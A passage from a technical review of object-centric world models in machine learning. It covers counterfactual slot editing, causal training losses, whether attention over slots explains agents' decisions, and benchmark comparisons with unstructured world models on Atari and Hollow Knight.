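With ISA's response of 0.09, setting the scale number to make an object 50% larger makes it only about 4% larger. ISA computes this number from how widely a slot's attention spreads, so it describes the object's size. But it has little effect on the decoder's output, presumably because the decoder gets the size from the appearance vector. A person could therefore read the number correctly and still be wrong about the effect of changing it.

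GeoCo-SAVi fixes this partly with a decoder whose filters widen as the scale number grows. With a conventional decoder, the size response was 0.72. Huang and colleagues also trained the model on transplants, which combine one object's appearance with another's position and scale. A loss penalises differences in centre or extent between the transplanted object and the recipient. Without this loss, swapping appearances shifted an object's centre by about 1 pixel in a 64-pixel image, compared with 0.4 pixels for the full model.

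On the more realistic MOVi-C videos, GeoCo-SAVi still scored 86.5% for moving objects and 84.9% for resizing them. But its FG-ARI on the same videos was only 0.19, so its slots often didn't match objects. The scores can be high anyway because the target comes from the slot's own mask. A slot that held half of the red block and half of the blue one would score 100% if both halves moved together.

These scores also don't measure dynamics. Dyn-O's colour swaps included a rollout, but colour is an easy case because it shouldn't change how anything moves. Even when only the edited object changes in the image, there may be leakage that only the transition model uses. Such leakage is most likely to matter near contact, where Ferraro and colleagues saw particle values shift too early.

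### One edit and twelve steps

The experiment closest to the full test used a model without slots. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, simulated two discs that collide in a box. Their recurrent model received noisy positions and velocities, and its state was a single vector of 192 numbers. They trained it on ordinary trajectories and on copies with one disc's velocity changed along one axis.

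For each pair of trajectories, they subtracted the original hidden state from the changed one. They then found a few directions $U$ that captured most of these differences, and fitted a simple map from the discs' true state and the requested change to the amounts $c$ to add along each direction. At test time they edited the state once,

$$z^* = z + Uc,$$

and let the model run for 12 steps without new observations. They compared the result with a simulator given the same change in velocity.

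Four directions were enough to meet the criteria Liu and Chen had set in advance, and enough newly trained models reproduced the result to satisfy their replication rule. Liu and Chen warn against equating these directions with the scene's four velocity components. The same map could change both components of one disc's velocity at once, although they had fitted it only to changes in one component at a time.

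Position edits failed the specificity controls. Even a successful velocity edit spread quickly from the four directions into the rest of the hidden state. The directions could therefore be used to change the velocities, but they did not hold the velocities separately from the rest of the state.

An unstructured state can thus support a correct and lasting edit, which weakens the argument that only slots make this possible. But Liu and Chen needed paired trajectories with known changes to find the directions, and they had to repeat the search for each trained model. With a well-bound slot, a researcher would at least know which numbers to start with. None of the slot-editing experiments above include the corresponding comparison with a simulator.

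### Hiding objects during training

Nam and colleagues built a training method around hiding slots. Their model, Causal-JEPA (C-JEPA), picks some objects at random and hides their slots throughout the recent history, except in the earliest frame $t_0$. A hidden slot $i$ at time $\tau$ gets a stand-in:

$$\tilde z_\tau^i = \phi(z_{t_0}^i) + e_\tau.$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned linear map and $e_\tau$ encodes the time. Nam and colleagues call the visible first frame the identity anchor. Slots have no fixed order, so without an anchor the predictor would have no information about which object to fill in.

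The loss covers the hidden part of the history and the whole of the future:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{t_0 < \tau \le t}\; \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat z_\tau^i - z_\tau^i \rVert^2 + \sum_{\tau > t}\; \sum_{i} \lVert \hat z_\tau^i - z_\tau^i \rVert^2\Bigg],$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden objects and $t$ is the present. Suppose the red block slides into the blue one and bounces off. If C-JEPA hides the red block after the first frame, the predictor can't simply extend its latest movement. The blue block's sudden start shows when the collision happened and roughly how hard it was, so using the blue slot lowers the loss. After training, the model sees the full history.

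Nam and colleagues tested C-JEPA on CLEVRER's questions about videos of collisions. The counterfactual questions ask what would happen if, for example, one object were absent. The table shows the percentage of these questions answered correctly with seven slots and two encoders.

| Slots hidden | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 60.2 |
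| 3 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 34.1 |

With VideoSAUR slots, hiding four objects raised accuracy by 21 points. This scoring magnifies the gain because a question counts as correct only if every option is answered correctly. Accuracy on single options rose less, from 79.5% to 88.7%. With SAVi slots, accuracy peaked at two hidden objects and fell below the starting point as more were hidden. Nam and colleagues conclude that the best amount of masking depends on how robust the slots are. For control, better slots can make masking unnecessary.

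In this evaluation, C-JEPA predicted how the actual video would continue, and a separate network learned to answer the questions from the resulting slots. The evaluation never removed an object from a rollout. The gain is therefore good evidence that masking makes the predicted slots more informative about interactions, but much weaker evidence that deleting a slot would produce the right future. Hiding random pieces of the slot sequence instead of whole objects also generally improved accuracy on CLEVRER, though less consistently, so part of the benefit seems to come from masking in general.

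Nam and colleagues call C-JEPA "causal" in the sense that its predictions run from past to future and stay stable when objects are hidden. They don't claim that it identifies causes, and they didn't check the learned dependencies against a known causal graph. Masking changes only what the predictor receives, not the recorded events, so anything informative about a hidden object can help predict it, including its effects. If C-JEPA hides the robot arm, the red block's movement reveals where the arm went, although the block doesn't move the arm.

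### Running the world twice

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, changed the events themselves. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it twice, once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which is usually to do nothing. Everything else is the same, including the random noise, so the action must have caused any difference between the two futures:

$$\Delta z = z^a - z^{a_\varnothing}.$$

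Restoring the state exactly requires care. An early version for a block-pushing task restored the objects' poses but not the simulator's internal record of contacts, and replays differed by 1.6 units.

The slot version of the model first predicts what would happen without the action. A mask $m$ then determines which slots the action enters, and gates on the links between slots determine how its effect spreads. Training adds five losses to the usual prediction error:

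| Loss | What it trains the model to do |
|---|---|
| Effect | Match the true difference $\Delta z$ |
| Support | Let the action enter the slots that respond immediately |
| Propagation | Open the link from $i$ to $j$ if $j$ starts to respond one step after $i$ |
| Invariance | Predict no effect on slots that never respond, and close the links into them |
| Context | Predict the same effect when only irrelevant features of the scene change |

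The support loss compares the mask with each slot's share of the immediate response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_i y^i \log m^i, \qquad y^i = \frac{\lVert \Delta z^i \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert \Delta z^k \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose an action changes the red block's slot by 0.3 and the blue block's slot by 0.1 in the first step, and their targets are 0.9 and 0.1. A mask with those values gives a loss of about 0.33. A mask that puts 98% of the action into a wall clock's slot and 1% into each block's slot gives a loss of 4.6. The label comes from comparing the two runs, so nobody has to label the red block as the target.

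Resani and Shi tested this in an artificial system with seven slots. Four slots held objects arranged in a ring, where a push on one object passed to the next. The other three held nuisance variables, which the action couldn't affect but which had a 0.95 correlation with it in the training data. The test data reversed this correlation. Each action consisted of a contact point and a push, and didn't specify which object it targeted.

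| Model | Right slot chosen (%) | Prediction error ($\times 10^{-3}$) | Effect error ($\times 10^{-3}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action available to all slots, effect loss | No mask | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| Sparse mask | 0 | 8.70 | 11 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss | 0 | 8.55 | 10 |
| Sparse mask, effect and support losses | 99.95 | 3.43 | 0.93 |

The sparse mask put the action into a single slot, but sparsity doesn't determine which slot, and in every test case it was a nuisance slot. Adding the effect loss didn't help, because the later message passing could carry the effect from any slot to wherever it was needed.

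The jump to 99.95% may not be due to the support loss alone. Resani and Shi also lowered the mask's temperature in that version, which makes the mask sharper, and didn't run a control with the same temperature. In an easier system with three objects and one nuisance variable, even the plain sparse mask ranked the right object above the others every time. So sparsity doesn't always fail, but it can fail completely when something irrelevant moves with the action.

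The propagation loss had a similar benefit. Nearly all the gates stayed open without it, but when it was included, averaging the gates and keeping those above 0.5 recovered exactly the four true links of the ring in all three training runs. However, it also made the prediction of the action's direct effect less accurate.

### From artificial variables to images

Resani and Shi also trained a version on the frozen VideoSAUR slots that C-JEPA uses for block pushing, leaving out the support and propagation losses. They compared it with C-JEPA-style masking and with a control trained on both runs as ordinary examples, with no comparison between them.

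| Block pushing from images | Masking | Same data, no comparison | Do-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted position (pixels) | 39.0 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Error in the action's effect when the block moves (pixels) | 20.3 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Detecting whether the block will move (AUROC) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Do-JEPA beat masking on all three measures, but the control did even better on the first two. Most of the improvement over masking therefore seems to come from training on what happens under a second action, not from the special losses.

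The effect loss did better in models with a single undivided state. When Resani and Shi used it to fine-tune LeWorldModel, the error in predicted effects, measured in the model's latent space, was 28.4% lower than with the same data and no comparison. In a readout of the block's actual movement, the error was also lower for actions like those in training, but it was 3% higher for a differently chosen set of actions that moved the block. In a second environment, where a robot finger pushes a block, training from scratch with the effect loss reduced errors in predicted effects by about 20% when the block's mass and friction changed, but made ordinary predictions more than 50% worse. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided nearly all of this decline.

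The method needs a simulator that can restore its exact state, two runs for every example, and a known action and reference action. A real robot could repeat a push, but never from exactly the same state with the same noise. The support and propagation losses also need slots that already match objects, the right number of slots, one direct target per action, and frames close enough together to show which object responded first. The 99.95% result therefore assumes that the slots are right and shows that a model can then learn where an action enters.

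### How a good predictor can be wrong about causes

In the artificial system, the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action enters the system. It also had the lowest effect error, so a model can do well on a test of what actions change even when its internal structure is wrong.

Ordinary test data can also hide simpler mistakes. Suppose the red block pushes the blue block along in 990 of 1,000 recorded steps and moves alone in the other 10. One model always moves the two together. It is perfect on the 990 steps and wrong by 5 cm on the 10, so its mean squared error is $10 \times 25 / 1000 = 0.25$ cm². Another model has the right causal structure but is off by 0.6 cm at every step, so its mean squared error is 0.36 cm². The first model has the lower prediction error but fails when someone edits the red block's position. Kim therefore recommends testing models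 by substituting actions that were absent from training and by intervening directly on objects.

A low frame rate can also make indirect effects look direct. If A affects B and B affects C between two frames, B and C appear to respond at the same time, just as they would if A affected both directly. Resani and Shi varied the number of interaction steps between observations. As the number rose from one to four, the $F_1$ score for direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while prediction error stayed almost constant. The model could still learn which objects an effect eventually reached.

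Recorded actions may also depend on something the model never sees. If a human operator pushes hard only when a block feels heavy, hard pushes may appear to move blocks less in the records. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove that ordinary records are enough to determine the correct distribution of outcomes for each action if the recorded history includes everything that influenced the choice of action and some standard conditions hold. One of these conditions is that the records contain examples of those actions.

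Even then, the records don't show what another action would have done on a particular occasion. Suppose pushes A and B each topple a block in half of all trials. In one possible world, both pushes would topple the same blocks, while in another, A would topple exactly the blocks that B would leave standing. Each trial has only one push, so a model of either world fits the records perfectly. But if A has just toppled a block, B would also have toppled it only in the first world. Yang and colleagues prove the general point with a similar pair of models.

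WhatIf is their design for answering such questions. If an arm has pushed the red block into the blue one, the model infers the masses, friction and random disturbances that explain the observed movement. It then replaces the push with another action, such as a grasp, and predicts the outcome under the same conditions. The model generates the graph of links between objects from the action, so the grasp can remove the link from the red block to the blue one. SPARTAN's links also change with the situation, but WhatIf regenerates its links for each alternative action while holding the inferred conditions fixed. An object with no incoming links under either action keeps its observed outcome exactly. Slot edits are supposed to isolate objects in this way, but if the model wrongly omits a link, it cannot predict the real effect.

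Yang and colleagues propose a round trip for training the model without records of alternative outcomes. The model predicts what B would have done, infers the conditions from that prediction, and must then recover the observed result of A. This prevents the inferred conditions from depending on which action was taken, but it doesn't distinguish the two worlds. In the second world, the blocks that A topples are exactly those that would stand under B, so the round trip succeeds there too. Choosing between the worlds must rely on the model's assumptions or on a simulator that can try both pushes on the same block. WhatIf can use such paired runs, and the paper describes experiments to test it with them but reports no results.

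## Does attention over slots explain an agent's decisions?

Knowing what every slot in a world model represents may not tell us why the agent lifted its arm. The transition model only predicts what an action would lead to. A policy network chooses the action, and many agents also have a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. In several recent agents, both networks use attention over the slots, which gives each slot a weight. These weights are not necessarily the agent's reasons for acting, though they are easy to interpret that way.

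### How a policy reads a set of slots

A policy has to turn an unordered set of slots into one decision. The usual method adds a target token, a learned vector that attends to all the slots but doesn't describe an object itself. A small network turns the token's output into probabilities for the possible actions. A value network likewise uses its own token to estimate future reward.

Suppose the attention weights just before the arm rises are 0.7 for the red block's slot, 0.2 for the arm's and 0.1 for the blue block's. The weights add up to one and each belongs to something a person can name, so the obvious reading is that the arm rose because of the red block.

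### SOLD and its attention maps

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robot arms with a world model built on SAVi's slots. The researchers first trained SAVi on about a million frames of random behaviour, then kept adjusting it while the agent learned. Random movements rarely lift a block, and when they froze SAVi, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructed images. SOLD's transition model uses one kind of attention for each slot to read its own past and another for slots at the same time step to exchange information.

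The policy, the value network and a third network that predicts reward take the whole history of slots as input. Each has an output token for every time step, which serves as the target token, and four spare tokens for intermediate results. A built-in bias lowers the attention scores of older slots. The policy and value networks learn from 15-step rollouts inside the world model.

The eight test tasks involve reaching for a target, pushing a block or picking one up. The agent can recognise the target by a known colour in four of them, and the target is the odd one out in the rest. The main comparisons are with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, an unstructured world model that learns to predict rewards and values without reconstructing images.

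| Success rate (%) | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known colour, average of four tasks | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 89.4 |
| Known colour, pushing only | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Odd one out, average of four tasks | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 74.6 |
| Odd one out, pushing only | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |

The version without slots had five times as many parameters as SOLD, so its poor results don't come from a lack of capacity. Each figure is based on three training runs, and results on some tasks varied a lot between runs. On the task of picking up the odd one out, SOLD averaged 56.4% with a standard deviation of 25 points.

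Mosbach and colleagues plotted the policy's attention during a pushing task to show what it had learned. They used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input reaches the output. The policy attended mainly to the robot and the green cube it had to push, and very little to the other blocks. It also attended to the red sphere that marked the goal, although the sphere had been hidden for 15 steps. To do this, it attended to the last moment when the sphere was visible, despite the bias towards recent slots.

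We would hope to see this from an agent that remembers its goal. But the picture shows only one episode, and Mosbach and colleagues didn't check whether the push would have gone elsewhere without that old slot.

### STICA and COMET

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) builds object relevance into the attention mechanism of its agent, STICA. A small network gives each slot $k$ a causality score $p_k$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the slot's object matters to the decision. "Causality" here means dependence between tokens, not cause and effect as defined in causal inference.

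STICA multiplies the ordinary attention weights by factors that depend on these scores, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one:

$$\text{target reads slot } k:\; p_k, \qquad \text{slot } i \text{ reads slot } j:\; p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Suppose the target token has a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.4 on each of two blocks, and the red block scores 0.9 and the blue block 0.1. Multiplying each block's weight by its score gives 0.36 for red and 0.04 for blue, while the target's weight on itself stays at 0.2. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.33 for the target, 0.60 for red and 0.07 for blue. Information passes most freely between two slots when both have high scores or both have low ones.

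STICA learns its five slots together with the rest of the agent and keeps a separate vector for the static background. Nishimoto and Matsubara tested it on eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated vehicle with a first-person camera drives to goals or presses buttons among obstacles. STICA's average return was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, 8.4 for TWM (the unstructured transformer model that STICA extends) and 3.7 for TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 was clearly better on one of the simpler tasks, with a return of 19.1 compared with STICA's 13.6. On three tasks with a fixed camera, STICA's success rates were 73.7%, 33.3% and 86.7%, compared with 72.7%, 15.6% and 77.2% for the best of the other agents.

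In the attention maps, STICA's value network attended almost only to the target, while the policy also gave some attention to other objects. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed the causality scores, attention spread over many objects and the agent learned noticeably less well on the two tasks they tried. The scores make it easier for attention to concentrate on a few slots, so we would expect sharper maps with them. The attention's concentration on the right object is more informative, but it still doesn't show how much that object affected any particular action.

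*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses the same attention mechanism in COMET, an agent that plans by searching a tree of predicted futures. COMET's slot encoder is frozen. Its transition model joins the action to each slot and passes every pair through the same small network, producing a separate version of the action for each object. The same push can therefore be represented differently for the red block and the blue one. Predicting all the slots from a single action vector worked poorly because information about every object had to fit into that vector.

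The eight test tasks include finding a target among coloured shapes, pushing a cube, lifting a block and shooting monsters in a video game. The baselines are four other agents. UniZero is an unstructured tree-search agent whose training method COMET adapts. The other three use slots: OCRL, which has no world model; OCDreamer; and SOLD, which was tested only on the three tasks it could handle. The results are learning curves from three runs per task, with no table of final scores. COMET learned faster and finished higher on two tasks that involve spotting the odd object out. It was about level with the others on the shooting game and on pushing one shape to a goal, and OCDreamer did better than COMET at pushing the cube and lifting the block. On average, COMET led early in training.

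The paper describes COMET's scores as learned relevance weights rather than identified causal effects, and its pictures show why the distinction matters. In the shooting game, a background slot got a high score. In one of the two tasks where COMET did best, the value network's scores for the agent and the target are incorrect, according to the captions. From the pictures, we can't tell whether the value network didn't need those objects or used them despite their scores.

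They also show the scores alone, although a slot's influence depends on the score times the ordinary attention weight. A slot with a score of 0.8 and a weight of 0.1 gets 0.08 before rescaling. A slot with a score of 0.2 and a weight of 0.6 gets 0.12, so the slot scored as less relevant receives more attention.

Tree search adds another step between attention and action. COMET runs 50 simulations per decision, and the policy network only suggests which moves to try. Suppose it prefers "left", but the search finds better outcomes on the right and visits "right" 30 times and "left" 20 times. COMET raises the visit counts to the power $1/\mathbb{T}$, with a temperature $\mathbb{T}$ of 0.25, and turns them into probabilities:

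$$p(\text{right}) = \frac{30^4}{30^4 + 20^4} \approx 0.84.$$

The attention map for the current state would explain the preference for "left", which the search overrode. Explaining the move to the right would also require knowing what the value network responded to in the imagined states.

### What a large weight leaves out

Lei and colleagues' warning about attention weights in transition models also applies to policies. Attention multiplies each slot's value by its weight, so a slot with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1.

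This mismatch occurs in trained networks. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each weighted value vector in BERT, a language model. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two passages of text. The paper found that the marker's value vectors are short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributes little. BERT seems to put attention there when a layer has nothing useful to collect. Ordinary words showed almost no such relation, and the lengths typically varied by only about 22% around their average. Weights can therefore be a fair guide to most inputs but badly wrong about a few. In an agent, an empty slot or a background slot could play the same role as the marker.

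Transformer layers also mix information between slots. In COMET, the slots pass through two such layers before the policy reads them, so the vector for "the red block" may also describe the blue block by the time the policy attends to it. STICA's policy has ten layers of its own, and a low score doesn't fully shut an object out. If red scores 0.9 and blue scores 0.1, the red slot reads the blue one with a factor of $0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$. The target then reads the red slot with a factor of 0.9, so the indirect route from blue to the target has a factor of about 0.16, compared with 0.1 for the direct route. The actual amounts also depend on the ordinary weights and the rescaling.

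STICA's maps average the attention over all layers, which doesn't trace such routes. Attention Rollout does trace them, but it ignores the values.

Leakage between slots can make an attention map misleading even in a single layer. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed STICA's separate background vector, one slot came to represent the background, along with faint traces of other objects. The policy then attended to the background much more. They suggest that it was exploiting the object information there by accident. Anyone who read the map by its slot labels would have concluded that the agent was reacting to the background itself. COMET's encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot, and a high score for that slot can't show which of them mattered.

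### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers who study language models debated this question in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions by attending to words. If the attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when that word is removed. The average rank correlation with that measure ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

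Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". With other weights, it attended to "was" instead and gave the same score of 0.01. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected this argument. The network learned to compute its attention weights jointly with the rest of the model, so replacing them by hand creates a network that training did not produce. They also pointed out that an explanation can be valid even if others exist.

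"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the network with equal weights on all words. On a news dataset, this barely changed the F1 score (0.960 against 0.964), so the learned weights added little there. On medical records about diabetes, it lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They also managed to train whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that sees one word at a time. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. On records about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones.

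Jain and Wallace found that, on film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37 for a recurrent network, but about 0.65 for a network that processed each word separately before attending. In the recurrent network, each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours, which may be why the attention weights were less informative. By analogy, an agent's decisions should be easier to explain if it attends to slots before mixing information between them.

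Later work mostly stopped treating this as a yes-or-no question. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) separates faithful explanations, which reflect what the model used, from plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can have one property without the other. The COMET paper is judging plausibility when it calls a score incorrect, because it compares the score with what a person thinks should matter. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to repair attention, including sparser weights, and cites researchers who questioned the need for attention as an explanation when other measures of importance exist. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still treats attention as a partial explanation, but checks it by removing the sentences with the highest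 weights.

### Removing the most attended slot

The same check would work for slots. Take a trained agent in a given state and record its action probabilities $\pi$. Find the slot $i^*$ with the highest weight, remove it and compute the probabilities again. Then put it back, remove another slot $r$ chosen at random and compare the two changes:

$$\Delta = D(\pi, \pi_{-i^*}) - D(\pi, \pi_{-r}).$$

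$D$ can be half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities with and without a slot. Suppose the agent lifts its arm with probability 0.8 and moves it left or right with probability 0.1 each. Without the red block's slot, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so $D$ is 0.5. Without a lamp's slot, they are 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, so $D$ is 0.02. The difference of 0.48 supports the claim that the arm rose because of the red block. If $\Delta$ is near zero over many states, the weights are no better than chance at finding the slots that matter.

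In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention in text classifiers by setting one weight to zero and rescaling the others, so that the weighted sum didn't shrink to a size that never occurred in training. Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights were far apart. In at least 84% of cases on each of four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class, although these models usually attended to ten or fewer sentences, about as many items as a small set of slots. Several sentences often contain the same evidence, so the network can classify the text without any one of them. Removing items in order of their gradients often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in order of attention.

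Slots need a few extra precautions:

- The removal has to happen before any layer mixes the slots. In COMET, that means before the two shared layers, not just in the policy.
- In SOLD, it has to cover the object's whole history, or the policy can read the red block from the previous frame.
- The random slot should hold a visible object. SOLD leaves spare slots empty, and beating an empty slot proves little.
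- With tree search, one should also repeat the search without the slot and see whether the chosen move changes.

A policy that was never trained on scenes with a missing slot may also behave strangely just because the scene is unfamiliar. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise this problem for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network. Blurring or masking pixels can produce images the game could never show, so they changed the state of the game instead. In Breakout, a map had highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the bricks, the tunnel moved to the other side, but the highlighting did not move with it.

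To test whether a policy uses the slot for a red block, one can delete the slot, or remove the block from the simulator and encode the new scene. If only removing the block changes the action, the policy probably gets the block's position from somewhere else, such as a neighbouring slot that also encodes it. If only deleting the slot changes the action, the policy may just be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

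Such checks are rare in research on agents. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. None of the nine claims based on attention had such evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of these maps in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory.

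Two studies of agents that attend to image regions came closer to testing whether attention explains an agent's decisions. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) removed every region whose weight was less than a tenth of the largest, and the agent's scores in four Atari games did not drop. This shows that the agent could do without those regions, but it doesn't show that the agent needed the ones it attended to most. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (2022) compared the effect of deleting the most attended regions with that of deleting random ones.

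| Work | Attention over | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues (SOLD) | Slots | No slots; they show attention maps |
| Nishimoto and Matsubara (STICA) | Slots | The causality scores, in a separately trained agent; no single slots |
| *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (COMET) | Slots | No slots; they show pictures of the scores |
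| *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* | Image regions | The least attended regions |
| *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* | Image regions | The most attended regions and random ones |
| Serrano and Smith | Words or sentences | The most attended item and a random one |

For all three slot agents, the evidence that attention explains individual decisions consists of pictures. The agents' success rates don't show that it does, since a policy can act well on information from slots that have low weight in its attention map.

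*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) ranks slots without using attention. It trains a linear probe on each slot to predict the action, and the best-scoring slots were the useful ones. With up to eight slots, one slot held nearly all the useful information, and policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour using any other slot failed completely. This is a stronger result than an attention map because it links the ranking to performance. However, it shows which slots are enough to train a new policy, and an existing policy may use different ones.

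Slots also allow a more thorough test than words do. Serrano and Smith couldn't try every combination of removals, because the number doubles with each added item. STICA has five slots, so there are only 32 combinations. Running the policy on all of them would show, for any single decision, the smallest set of slots whose removal changes the action, including cases where removing either of two slots alone has no effect but removing both does.

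## Do agents perform worse with object slots than with unstructured world models?

Few developers would use readable slots if they made agents much worse, but there is no sign of a general penalty so far. Agents with slots have mostly matched unstructured ones, and SOLD, STICA and COMET matched or beat them on average. The largest gains have come on tasks that involve comparing or arranging several objects. However, there is at least one clear failure, and in many of the successes the agent with slots also had some other advantage.

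Suppose an agent with slots lifts a block in 80% of trials and an unstructured one in 60%. If the slots come from a network pretrained on millions of photographs, while the other agent learned vision from scratch, the pretraining may explain the 20-point gap. Labels on the important objects, extra training data, more computation or more careful tuning could also explain it. In a fair comparison, both agents get the same amount of each, and the only difference is whether the state is divided into objects.

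### Agents without a world model

*An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared slots with other image representations in agents that had no world model. The agents learned by trial and error with PPO, a standard algorithm for improving a policy. Some received slots from a pretrained encoder, while others received either a single vector for the whole image or one vector for each region.

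In the simplest task, a red ball had to reach a blue square without touching anything else. All the agents except those with a pretrained single vector succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the ball had to push the square to a goal, SLATE was the only slot encoder that worked well, and a plain convolutional network trained together with the policy did about as well.

Slots helped agents a lot when the target was the odd one out. Agents with slots from SLATE or Slot Attention did nearly as well as an agent that received the true state, while agents with one vector per region failed. SOLD later showed a similar pattern.

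The policy also had to be able to compare the slots. Yoon and colleagues normally used a transformer to combine them. When they instead used a network that read the slots as one long list, success at finding the odd object fell from 97.9% to 23.8%, while success at reaching the blue square fell only from 98.5% to 90%. The list may have worked so badly partly because slots come in an arbitrary order.

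### Atari and Hollow Knight

Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, added object slots to STORM, an unstructured world model based on a transformer. STORM could reconstruct the background of the video game Hollow Knight but left out the player and the enemy. In the new version, OC-STORM, a person chooses the important objects and outlines them in six frames of each Atari game, or 12 frames for each Hollow Knight boss. Cutie, a pretrained video-tracking network, then finds these objects in every frame and produces a vector for each, which serves as its slot. The world model also keeps one vector for a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the whole screen.

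The Atari test allows 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 games. Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

| Normalised Atari score (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 106.6 | 33.2 |
| DreamerV3 with Cutie's object vectors | 119.4 | 42.6 |
| STORM | 114.2 | 42.5 |
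| STORM with object masks only | 107.2 | 35.5 |
| STORM with SAM2's object vectors | 124.6 | 35.0 |
| STORM with Cutie's object vectors (OC-STORM) | 134.8 | 43.8 |

OC-STORM beat STORM in 18 of the 26 games and did worse in seven. Its mean human-normalised score was 20.6 points higher, but more than half of that gain came from one game, Krull. STORM scored 6,522 there and OC-STORM 9,715, compared with 2,666 for a human and 1,598 for random play, which gives normalised scores of 461% and 760%. That 299-point difference, divided by 26 games, adds 11.5 points to the mean. The median, which one extreme game can't move much, rose by only 1.3 points.

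Most of the benefit came in the 13 games where the tracking networks could reliably find every object that mattered. In those games, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%, while in the other 13 it rose from 80.8% to 83.4%. Zhang and colleagues kept the image of the whole screen because walls and tunnels are hard to describe as objects. Cutie can also lose track of one of several identical enemies.

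A model's configuration can affect its score as much as adding object vectors does. Zhang and colleagues ran every model in a light configuration, in which DreamerV3 had a mean score of 106.6%. DreamerV3's original results on the same games have a mean of 128.2%, and this 21.6-point difference is larger than the 12.8 points that DreamerV3 gained from object vectors. DIAMOND, an unstructured world model that generates images, had a mean of 145.9%, which is higher than OC-STORM's, but it took 2.9 days to train on one GPU, compared with 0.2 days for OC-STORM.

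Hollow Knight has much more complex graphics. The agents had about three hours of play to learn to fight each boss, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Fights won (%) | STORM | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| Hornet Protector | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Mage Lord | 5.0 | 48.0 |
| Mantis Lords | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Mawlek | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Pure Vessel | 0.0 | 0.0 |

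OC-STORM won fewer fights against God Tamer even though its average return there was higher (41.7 versus 35.0). The return mainly counts damage to the boss, so an agent can improve its return without winning more often.

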